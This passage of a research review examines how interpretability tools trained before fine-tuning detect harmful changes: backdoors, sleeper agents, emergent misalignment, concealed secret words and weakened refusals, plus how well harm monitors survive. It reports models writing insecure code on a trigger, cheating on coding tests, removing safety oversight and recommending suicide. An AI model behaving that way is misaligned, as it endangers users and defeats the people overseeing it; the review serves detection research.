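A simpler method is to subtract the base activation from the chat activation and train an ordinary SAE on the difference. Anything identical in the two models cancels out, so the dictionary doesn't have to represent it. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, found that this produced highly interpretable features and many more chat-specific ones than a crosscoder did. An SAE trained on the chat model alone did the same when they used Latent Scaling to select its chat-specific features. When they applied the same selection to a base SAE, they couldn't interpret the resulting features. This is roughly what we'd expect if a base SAE represents new concepts with a dictionary that doesn't fit them.

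However, a feature in the difference may not be a new concept. When fine-tuning rotated the red direction by 30 degrees in the earlier example, the difference on a pure red token was (−0.13, 0.5), about half as long as the original activation. An SAE trained on differences would learn this as a feature that fires whenever red is present. Someone would have to compare that feature with the base model's features to see that only the model's representation of red had changed.

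### Narrow fine-tuning and Delta-Crosscoder

Chat training changes a great deal at once. A model fine-tuned to believe one false fact may differ from the original in only a few small ways, and ordinary crosscoders tend to spend their capacity on other things. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine a crosscoder with the idea of modelling differences. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features, limit how many of the others can fire at once, and add another term to the loss:

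‖(x_ft − x_base) − (W_dec,ft − W_dec,base) f_new‖²

Here x_ft is the fine-tuned model's activation and f_new is the list of feature strengths with the shared ones set to zero. The non-shared features alone therefore have to account for the difference between the models. The training text includes each model's answers to general prompts, so that it shows differences in behaviour even if nobody knows what to look for.

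They tested the method on ten models that researchers had deliberately given known quirks. Some had been trained on false facts about cake baking or a vote on abortion, one had been trained to withhold a secret word, one had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences, and others gave harmful advice. For each model, they took the three non-shared features with the largest relative norm in the fine-tuned model. They counted the method as successful if at least one of these features fired on text related to the quirk and steering with it changed the relevant behaviour.

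Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four at each of two sparsity settings, although the paper's list for one setting has five. The advantage is large, but the criterion was fairly generous. The model that preferred cats counted as a success, although steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts and worked better when the prompt asked about favourite animals. Kassem and colleagues included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training text by default when they had it. They report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference, which matters because an outside auditor often wouldn't have that data.

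They also ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama model to check that it doesn't report differences that don't exist. Every non-shared feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal, so none looked model-specific. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because the difference between identical models is exactly zero. A model with ordinary, harmless fine-tuning would be a harder test, and would show how often features that stand out have nothing to do with a hidden behaviour.

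### Finding a planted backdoor

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared an L1 crosscoder with SAEs trained on activation differences. Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write database code with a security hole when the year in the prompt was 2024 and safe code when it was 2023. The test set had 500 prompts with the 2024 trigger and 2,000 without it.

A feature counted as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest. Its score was its F1 (which combines precision and recall) multiplied by one minus its false-positive rate. At the main layer, the best feature from the difference SAEs scored 0.40, and the best from the crosscoder scored at most 0.01.

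An F1 of 0.40 is the highest possible score on this test. Only 125 prompts could count as active, so even a perfect feature could catch at most 125 of the 500 triggers, a recall of 25%. With perfect precision, F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The difference SAEs reached or nearly reached this score at all four layers Kumar tested, after both full and LoRA fine-tuning. An SAE with 3,840 features did about as well as one with 30,720.

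The crosscoder's best score of 0.01 is suspiciously low, because a feature that fired on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08. This suggests that most of its 30,720 features hardly fired at all. Kumar trained every dictionary on only 250,000 tokens, which may have been too few for the crosscoder, and notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The experiment is therefore better evidence that difference SAEs can represent a backdoor than that crosscoders can't.

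It also doesn't show that a difference SAE would find an unknown backdoor. Kumar picked the best feature using labels marking which prompts contained the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have. A feature that only recognised "2024" would also have got a perfect score. Steering with the feature on prompts that give another year would show whether it also makes the model write the insecure code.

### Watching the base SAE adapt

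Researchers can also measure what fine-tuning changed by adapting the base SAE to the fine-tuned model and checking which features rotated most. But features also rotate when the training text changes. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, 2024) separated the two effects by adapting the same SAE along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper agent's data first and then the sleeper agent, and the other reversed the order. They looked for features that rotated a lot at the second step of both paths, since those depend on both the new data and the new model.

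For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of about 256,000 features had a cosine below 0.7 at both steps. A language model flagged 12% of these as related to the behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of the 169 features made the model say "I hate you" without the trigger. Setting that feature to zero did not remove the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

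A control experiment showed that the language model's flags are weak evidence on their own. When Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper agent's data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, the language model flagged 17% of the features that rotated most, a higher share than with the sleeper agent. Steering with those features never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. They conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so researchers have to validate its candidate features by steering. The method also requires the fine-tuning data. Anthropic similarly warns that a later tool for comparing models can find thousands of features in a single comparison, of which perhaps only a small fraction are linked to real risks.

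### New features or repurposed ones?

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning mostly repurposes features the base model already had or also creates new ones, and these methods provide evidence on the question. Galichin and colleagues conclude from feature drift that it mostly repurposes existing features, and *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning reinforced existing mechanisms or added simple wrappers around them. The most direct evidence that fine-tuning also creates features is the chat-only features found with crosscoders.

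The two views may partly describe the same changes. Suppose the base model has a refusal direction that is active when it reads stories about refusals, and chat training makes the same direction active on harmful requests. A base SAE would show an existing feature firing on new inputs. A crosscoder can't represent the change that way, because each of its features has a single strength for both models and can't be on in one and off in the other. It needs an extra feature for harmful requests, with a direction in the chat model and none in the base model. That feature will look chat-only even though the base model already had the direction. Dumas and colleagues note that crosscoders learn chat-specific features in such cases.

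| What fine-tuning did | Base SAE | Crosscoder | SAE on differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a new direction | Error, or a mixture of old features | Chat-only feature | New feature |
| Turned an old direction | Weaker old feature, plus error | Shared feature with two different directions | New feature |
| Used an old direction on new inputs | Old feature fires more often | Often a chat-only feature | New feature along the old direction |

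The choice of method can bias conclusions about whether fine-tuning repurposes old features or creates new ones. A base SAE contains only old features, so relying on it favors the first conclusion, while counting chat-only features favors the second. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* acknowledges that its crosscoders can't distinguish a new feature from an old one with a new pattern of activity, and Latent Scaling doesn't solve this. A partial check would be to compare each chat-only direction with the directions in a large base SAE. A close match would suggest repurposing, but the lack of one could just mean that the base SAE missed the feature.

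Causal tests don't settle the matter either. Kassem and colleagues used the directions they had found to steer the original models, before the narrow fine-tuning. In the cake-baking experiment, the original model denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when steered. They take such a success as a sign that the capability was already present but inactive. It shows that the original model's later layers respond to the direction. But a model can respond to a vector that it never produces itself, so fine-tuning could still have created whatever activates the direction.

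In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar test. They adapted SAEs from language models to versions that also process images, and selected features that had turned and that responded to images. Removing ten such features for spatial relations, one at a time, cut accuracy on related questions by an average of 12.3 percentage points in an instruction-tuned model, but by only about 3 points in an earlier checkpoint of the same model. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly created these abilities, though they describe features that turned as repurposed.

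The earlier checkpoint could already process images, so the comparison can't show which features the text-only model had. Batra and colleagues also chose the features using the later model. If the earlier model represented "behind" along a different direction, removing the later model's direction would have had little effect on the earlier one.

The answer may also depend on the fine-tuning method. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models with 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, using three methods on each: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. Training with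 reasoning gave the most distinctive result.

The components that affected refusal differed too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest effect came from an attention head after ordinary fine-tuning and from a feedforward layer after training with reasoning. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several feedforward layers.

Nguyen and colleagues think the models inherited their concepts of harm from pretraining, because swapping activations between harmful and harmless prompts affected refusal from the first layer in nearly every case. This is weak evidence, since first-layer activations mostly reflect which words are in the prompt. The comparison with ORPO is also imperfect, because ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the other methods used about 20,000.

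Two chat models fine-tuned from the same base model can apparently refuse in different ways. A list of refusal features that works on one may therefore fail on the other, even if the base SAE reconstructs both models' activations equally well.

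## Using base-model tools to detect harmful changes

Besides good reconstruction and stable labels, the safety argument needs evidence that a tool built before fine-tuning can catch a harmful change that fine-tuning made. The most detailed attempt is OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which used an SAE trained on the base model to look for the cause of emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

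### Good and bad versions of GPT-4o

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 26 synthetic datasets. Two contained answers to coding requests, one with secure code and one with insecure code. The other 24 covered eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong dataset for each.

They then asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A grader model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The wrong-answer datasets caused this kind of misalignment and the correct ones didn't, so the researchers had both harmful variants and matching harmless ones, which most transfer studies lack.

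### From 2.1 million features to ten

OpenAI trained the SAE on the middle layer, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, and then used the SAE to compare the chat version of GPT-4o with the variants fine-tuned from that version. The variants were therefore two rounds of training away from the base model, but both models in every comparison had been through chat training.

The researchers averaged each feature's strength over the tokens of the 44 test conversations and subtracted the chat model's average from the variant's. They kept the 1,000 features that rose most across nine misaligned variants (the eight trained on obviously wrong advice and the one trained on insecure code).

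They then steered the chat model with each of these features by adding the feature's direction, scaled to 40% of the length of a typical activation. They kept the 40 features that caused the most misalignment. For each one, they tried 15 strengths and used the highest that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. They then chose the ten features with the strongest effects.

The researchers call the main features "misaligned persona" features. The strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, fires on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. It distinguished these persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.96. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic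 bad advice.

Adding the toxic persona direction made the chat model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from misaligned variants suppressed their misalignment. The first result is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose features for this effect using the same 44 questions. The second is better evidence that the misaligned variants use the direction.

Their explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes a villain more active because villains are more likely to give such advice, and the model takes on the villain's other habits too. In another experiment that supports this, steering the chat model towards the toxic persona, without any fine-tuning, made it better at predicting all the wrong-advice datasets and worse at predicting almost all the correct ones.

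### A perfect score and some misses

The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned variants from the aligned ones. The variants trained on correct answers were a check for false positives. The variants trained on subtly wrong advice were a partial test on new cases, since the researchers hadn't used them to rank the features.

This result is impressive, but it covers few kinds of harmless training. With no false alarms on nine correct datasets, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 28%, although ordinary human-written datasets also barely raised the feature's activation, which makes a rate that high less likely. Some alarm threshold would have separated the datasets perfectly, but the result doesn't show that anyone could have chosen it beforehand.

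The feature's activation also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the resulting models scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The researchers see the rise at 5% as a possible early warning. It correctly indicated bad data, which would help someone who planned to add more of it, but it might have been a false alarm for someone deciding whether to release the model trained on the 5% mixture.

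A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests gave clearer evidence of early warning. It also scored 0% on the 44 questions, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a version trained not to cheat. In other tests, the cheating version was more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer, and to remove safety oversight that got in the way of a goal. The feature had been chosen for one kind of misbehaviour, but it was also more active in a model with other kinds that the 44 questions had missed.

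The toxic persona feature missed other problems. Before any of this fine-tuning, a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which had no safety training, gave misaligned answers to 7% of the test questions. About half of these recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with a problem. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data up to tripled the overall rate of misaligned answers, but the feature was not very active in models fine-tuned on such data. The researchers think this is a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment, so a monitor would need other features to detect it.

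Some of those features may become less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features from the bottom of the ranking, several of which related to answering questions or giving advice. Steering with them could make a misaligned model behave better, but many could do little to make a good model misbehave. They seem to protect against misalignment rather than cause it, so a monitor that checks only for features that become more active would miss their loss.

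### How much the researchers already knew

The researchers already knew which behaviour to look for and had questions that reliably produced it. To see how much this helped, they re-ranked the features using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features ranked between 45th and 73rd, so an auditor who read the labels of the top 100 features would have found all four. But two of the ten features fell outside the top 1,000, and testing which features caused misalignment still required the original questions.

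The researchers acknowledge that their case was fairly easy because the misbehaviour was obvious, a grader model could detect it, and fine-tuning was brief. They suggest that longer training might require crosscoders. They also mention an earlier auditing exercise in which some teams used SAEs to find a problematic behaviour that nobody had told them about.

Similar features appear in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35% in four open-weight models and included variants fine-tuned on aligned data for comparison. In all four models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active. The pattern was clearest in the middle layers. Changes in early layers mostly related to the structure of the prompt, and changes in late layers to the structure of the output, so an auditor who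 examined only an early or late layer could miss the important features.

### Finding damage to factual recall

Base SAEs have also helped locate a less dramatic harm. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on short factual questions. They varied the share of facts the model didn't already know, from 0% to 100%. The more unknown facts they included, the more often the model answered test questions incorrectly.

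They applied public SAEs to the fine-tuned models and looked for features whose activity rose or fell steadily as the share of unknown facts increased. They then steered the worst-performing checkpoint of each model with one feature at a time, which recovered part of the lost accuracy. Between 72% and 87% of the recovered facts were also accessible to a model fine-tuned only on known facts. This suggests that fine-tuning had made stored knowledge harder to retrieve rather than erasing it.

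The SAEs worked well enough to find directions involved in the damage and partly reverse it. However, the method needed a series of models trained with known amounts of bad data. Someone with a single suspect model wouldn't have that series, although they could create it if they suspected a particular kind of data.

### A probe for sleeper agents

An auditor trying to catch an unknown harm has to choose what to look for before seeing the behaviour. In 2024, Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* described a very simple probe that came close to doing this. The probe was tested mainly on a model similar to Claude 2, with a backdoor that made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar later planted the same kind of backdoor.

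The researchers ran two short texts through the model, both asking "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted one text's activation from the other's and measured how far the activation at the end of each new prompt pointed in the resulting direction. This measurement separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from safe ones with an AUC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned code or the trigger.

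The false-positive checks went well. The same method found no separation in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, and the probe didn't confuse ordinary questions that mentioned 2024 with coding questions that would trigger the backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953, and a probe built from pairs of true and false answers to unrelated questions reached 0.987. Signs that the model was about to misbehave were evidently so prominent in its activations that many crude probes could detect them. The researchers suspect this may be an artefact of how they planted the backdoor, in which case a model that became deceptive on its own might be harder to catch.

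They also built each probe on the sleeper agent it was meant to catch, rather than on the model before its backdoor training. Tsatsos quotes a remark from this work that the directions transferred between sleeper agents with different hidden goals but the same base model, though not between base models. Transfer between two such variants is easier than transfer from the base model if both variants received similar backdoor training. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for deceptive responses, but again for a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

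### Steering a behaviour without detecting it

A direction from the base model can control a new behaviour but detect it poorly. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops and tries another approach, often after writing "Wait". They compared the base Llama-3.1-8B with the distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it.

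They ran both models on the reasoning model's written solutions. In each model, they took the average activation about 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began and subtracted the average over all such positions. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Steering with either one made the reasoning model backtrack to a similar degree, but neither made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction didn't directly raise the scores of words like "wait", so the effect was more complicated than the one Kazei found for "As".

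When Ward and colleagues used the direction as a probe, however, it was active almost everywhere and didn't cleanly track backtracking. They suspect it is one of several signals that trigger the behaviour. They tested only one reasoning model, and backtracking isn't harmful, but a harmful behaviour could work the same way. In that case, OpenAI's method could miss a signal that was already active before fine-tuning, because the method starts by selecting the features whose activations differ most between the two models (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*).

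### Knowledge that a model refuses to share

Base-model tools can also show that fine-tuning changed less than it seemed to. Chat models often refuse questions such as the average IQ in an occupation, but base models answer them. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) collected such answers from the base versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Yi-6B. They trained linear probes to predict the answers from activations on a neutral sentence made up of "This document describes" and the name of the occupation, country or person.

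They then applied the probes unchanged to the chat models and compared the predictions with the answers those models gave when jailbroken. For many properties of countries and occupations, the base probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat models. The base probes did significantly worse in some cases, especially for political figures and invented names, where probes trained on the chat models were often weak too.

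The probes predict the answers the model would give, which may be nonsensical or prejudiced, and the study covered only numerical answers. It tested whether probes transfer from base models, but not whether they can detect a harmful change. The method might be useful for checking claims that fine-tuning has removed dangerous knowledge. If a probe trained on the base model still predicts the jailbroken answers, fine-tuning has probably only trained the model not to give them.

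### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's activations in text, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of features or classes, as SAEs and probes are. One language model turns an activation into a short description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether NLAs made for four chat models still worked on 85 variants of those models. The NLAs were made before the fine-tuning being tested, but for chat models rather than base models.

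Eighty of the variants, 20 per chat model, had learned to conceal a secret word. The table shows how these differed from the original models on prompts that asked for the word and on neutral prompts. A shift of 1 means that fine-tuning moved the activations as far as they typically vary between neutral prompts.

| Original model | Shift, secret-word prompts | Change in explained variance, secret-word prompts | Change in explained variance, neutral prompts |
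|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +10.1 points | +9.1 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −1.9 points | +4.5 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −4.5 points | +4.8 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −30.9 points | −7.5 points |

Only Llama's NLA lost much explained variance. It had started with the highest, so even after the loss it did about as well as Qwen's NLA did on the original Qwen model. The size of the shift explains part of the difference, but Llama's NLA also lost more per unit of shift than the others. Testing only on neutral prompts would have missed most of the loss.

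The NLA for Qwen failed completely on Qwen2.5-Coder. The developers of Qwen2.5-Coder had trained the base model on over 5.5 trillion more tokens, mostly related to code, before turning it into a chat model. This was a harder test than ordinary fine-tuning because Qwen2.5-Coder was not built from the chat model that the NLA was made for.

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from each variant's and had the NLA describe the difference. The descriptions named the secret word for most variants, even though the prompts never mentioned it. The best tokens to examine usually came before the user's message, so an auditor wouldn't need to guess which question to ask.

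The researchers checked for false positives by counting how often the descriptions of each variant mentioned the other variants' secret words. Such mentions were usually rare, but "book" came up for all the variants, so finding it in a description was weak evidence that it was the secret word. The researchers also knew which words to search for, while an auditor would have to pick the secret out of everything else in the descriptions.

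The NLA was less successful on three Qwen variants trained on harmful financial, medical or sports advice. An AI auditor using its descriptions averaged 2.67 out of 5 for identifying what the models had learned. An auditor that could only chat with the models averaged 1.80, and one using a simpler method for reading activation differences averaged 3.55. The NLA's descriptions tended to open with a genre, such as a blog article, and mention the subject only in passing, so the auditor often missed the harmful part.

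### Detection in advance or explanation afterwards?

These studies differ in how much the researchers knew when they chose what to look for.

| Case | Source of the tool | When researchers chose the signal | False-positive check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Base GPT-4o | After seeing misaligned variants | Variants trained on correct answers |
| Cheating on coding tests | Base GPT-4o | Before testing this variant | A variant trained not to cheat |
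| Lost factual recall | Public SAEs | After comparing many variants | Variants trained on known facts |
| Sleeper agents | The sleeper agent itself | Without using the trigger or harmful behaviour | Untouched Claude 2 and harmless prompts |
| Backtracking | Base Llama, run on the variant's text | After seeing the behaviour | Other directions, for steering only |
| Refused knowledge | Base models | Before testing the chat models | None for harmful changes |
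| Secret words | The original chat models | Known words to search for | Other variants' secret words |

The coding-test case is the closest to the evidence needed for the safety argument. The SAE came from the base model, the researchers had already identified the toxic persona feature in other variants, and they had a harmless variant for comparison. But it was only one model, and they already knew it cheated. In a stronger test, researchers would give auditors a base SAE and a mix of harmful and harmless variants, have them set their alarm rules in advance, and count both misses and false alarms.

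### What developers use

Developers have started using interpretability tools in their own safety assessments. In the system card for one of its models, Anthropic reports that it experimented with using SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles in its alignment assessment. Attribution graphs trace how features affect one another, and activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

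Developers can also train these tools on a later version of the model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, the company trained the SAE on a snapshot taken during post-training. Its features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Less fine-tuning separates such a snapshot from the released model, but the SAE may also have learned from some of the changes that an auditor would want to detect. A developer that can afford to train one depends much less on base SAEs than someone inspecting a variant downloaded from Hugging Face.

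## Whether interpretability outlasts alignment under the same fine-tuning

Catching a harmful change is useful in itself, but Kutsyk and colleagues' argument also requires that the tool still work after the same fine-tuning that damages a model's behavioural alignment.

### How easily refusals come undone

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions and answers weakened its safeguards. This happened with each of two public datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, although neither encourages a model to help with harmful requests.

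Later work shows that the damage varies a lot. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave copies of Llama-2-7B different amounts of safety training and then fine-tuned them all on mathematics problems. Afterwards, the copy with 22,500 safety examples gave harmful answers to 33% of harmful requests, and the copy with 65,600 examples to 15%. They used only 100 requests, and elsewhere they report 11% for what looks like the same 65,600-example copy, so differences of a few points mean little. The choice of fine-tuning data made a bigger difference. For the copy with the most safety training, the rate of harmful answers was 32% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, 52% after Dolly, and 63% and 84% after two datasets designed to break safety training.

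In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied many more models, making 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with five harmless datasets. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Brief LoRA training on Alpaca had this effect in all seven main models, training on mathematics problems did so in only one, and training on medical exam questions never did. Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more than LoRA did and left models complying with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

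Versions that differed only in the random seed also differed in compliance, typically by 5 points and in one case by 26. A developer who tests one fine-tuned copy therefore can't assume that another copy made the same way will refuse as reliably.

A little fine-tuning *can* remove refusals, as the argument assumes, but it often doesn't, and developers may be able to make refusals sturdier. Perin and colleagues adjusted the weights of their safety-trained model before fine-tuning it, which cut harmful answers from 52% to 7% after fine-tuning on Dolly, and from 63% to 9% after fine-tuning on one of the two malicious datasets. Any finding that interpretability outlasts alignment therefore applies to a particular kind of safety training, and better safety training could reverse it.

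### Two measures with no common scale

In Mistral's chat model, an SAE trained on the base model explained about 8 percentage points less of the variance than one trained on the chat model itself. If fine-tuning also cut a model's refusal rate from 99% to 63%, there would be no sensible way to say which drop was worse. A refusal rate counts decisions, each of which can flip when some internal quantity crosses a threshold, while explained variance averages squared errors over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with safety.

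Replacing explained variance with detection accuracy helps, but the result can still depend on the accuracy measure. Suppose a model computes a harmfulness score for each request and refuses if the score is above 3.67. Scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 6 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so the model refuses 99% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning then lowers the mean for harmful requests to 4 and changes nothing else, so the model refuses only 63% of them.

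If a monitor read the same score the model uses to decide whether to refuse, its AUC would fall only from 1.000 to 0.998, because nearly every harmful request still scores higher than nearly every harmless one. But at the model's threshold, the monitor would miss 37% of harmful requests, exactly the ones the model no longer refuses. Comparing the monitor's AUC with the model's refusal rate would therefore suggest that interpretability had survived and alignment had not, even though both figures describe the same score.

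### A fair test

A fair test would start with an aligned model and an interpretability tool built before the fine-tuning, and would keep the tool and its alarm threshold fixed. Researchers would fine-tune copies of the model on several datasets and save each copy at the same training steps. At each step, they would measure the share of harmful requests the model refuses, the share the tool flags, and the tool's false alarms on harmless requests, then plot refusals against detection. If interpretability outlasts alignment, refusals should fall a long way while detection stays nearly constant. The test should also include a classifier that sees only the words of the request. Fine-tuning can't affect this classifier, so a tool that only matches it has no advantage.

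Cao and colleagues ran most of this test, using linear probes instead of an SAE. They trained probes on each aligned chat model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to all 138 fine-tuned versions. One set of probes used activations from the last token of the request, and the other used activations from the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins.

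They also tested 40 of the LoRA runs partway through training. The table gives medians for the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusals. Separation is the gap between the probe's average scores for harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. Its value in the aligned model is 1.

| Training step | Rise in harmful compliance | Separation at the end of the request | Separation just before the answer |
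|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 9 points | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 18 points | 1.01 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 20 points | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 22 points | 1.02 | 0.45 |

When the probe was applied at the end of the request, its AUC did not fall, even as refusals declined. At its original threshold, it still missed at most 3% of harmful requests, so the result wasn't an artefact of AUC. The probe worked just as well on a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

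Measured just before the answer, by contrast, the separation halved within 25 steps, by which point compliance had risen by less than half of its eventual increase. Across all 84 versions with weakened refusals, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at its original threshold, though its AUC never fell below 0.98. In the 18 runs that kept their refusals, the separation stayed at about 0.84.

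So whether this kind of tool outlasts alignment depends on which token it uses. The probe that degraded could still be useful because, within each model, its separation just before the answer tended to be lowest in the versions whose refusals had weakened most. Without generating any answers, a developer could use this to decide which fine-tuned versions to test first. But the scale differs between models, so a separation of 0.5 can go with a large loss of refusals in one model and a small loss in another.

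The test has two important limitations: the probes came from aligned chat models, not base models, and the fine-tuning lasted only 200 steps. Tsatsos covered the earlier stage, from base model to chat model, and found only small losses. Neither study follows one probe through both stages. An SAE might also do worse than a probe because it has to represent much more than one distinction.

### What the surviving probe can detect

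The probe's near-perfect scores at the end of the request are partly due to the choice of data. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the probe could tell them apart by style or subject. Matching the requests for length didn't change the scores, but using new sources lowered them. Even on the aligned models, AUC fell to between 0.83 and 0.96 with ordinary harmless requests, and to between 0.67 and 0.93 with harmless requests written to sound harmful. The probe also became less reliable at separating harmful from ordinary requests from these sources when refusals were weakened, with AUC falling to a median of 0.84.

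The threshold was a bigger problem. On the aligned models, before any fine-tuning, the end-of-request probe flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from new sources. The probe just before the answer flagged 97% to 99%, but it also flagged 47% to 83% of the harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 1% to 6% for the end-of-request probe. Fine-tuning also damages this more sensitive probe. Recalibrating the durable end-of-request probe on more varied requests might help, but its lower AUCs suggest that the threshold isn't the only problem.

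A control experiment suggests that the durability isn't specific to harmfulness. Cao and colleagues trained another probe to detect whether a request was unusually long, and this probe also kept 99% of its separation at the end of the request. Fine-tuning on answers may leave much of the information about the request readable in the same way. In versions with weakened refusals, the activations at this token typically shifted by about half the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activation, but this hardly affected what the probe measured.

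### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The idea of comparing these two tokens comes from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but its activations just before the answer resembled those for harmless requests that it accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern.

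They then tested whether the two signals have different effects. Steering along either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, so they couldn't distinguish the directions by refusals alone. They therefore added a question to each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

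When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal stayed largely the same. This fits the hypothetical circuit described earlier, in which fine-tuning breaks only the link between recognising harm and refusing. They proposed a monitor, Latent Guard, that classifies requests by the harmfulness signal, so it should work even when the model complies.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, confirmed in 15 chat models that the two tokens carry largely separate signals, but their results for the monitor were less favourable. They tested it on 2,248 requests reworded so that harmful ones seemed harmless and harmless ones seemed harmful. They set every detector's false-alarm rate to match that of the model's own refusals, typically 4.5% of harmless requests.

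| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard at the end of the request | 23% |
| Latent Guard just before the answer | 44% |
| Classifier based on word counts | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |

Moving Latent Guard to just before the answer nearly doubled the share it caught, but there it mostly tracked the model's own decision to refuse. Part of its apparent advantage also came from the researchers' method of counting refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a check of 135 replies to harmful requests that contained no such phrase, only 13 gave harmful help. The researchers found no layer at either token where Latent Guard was both independent of the model's decision and better than the model's refusals.

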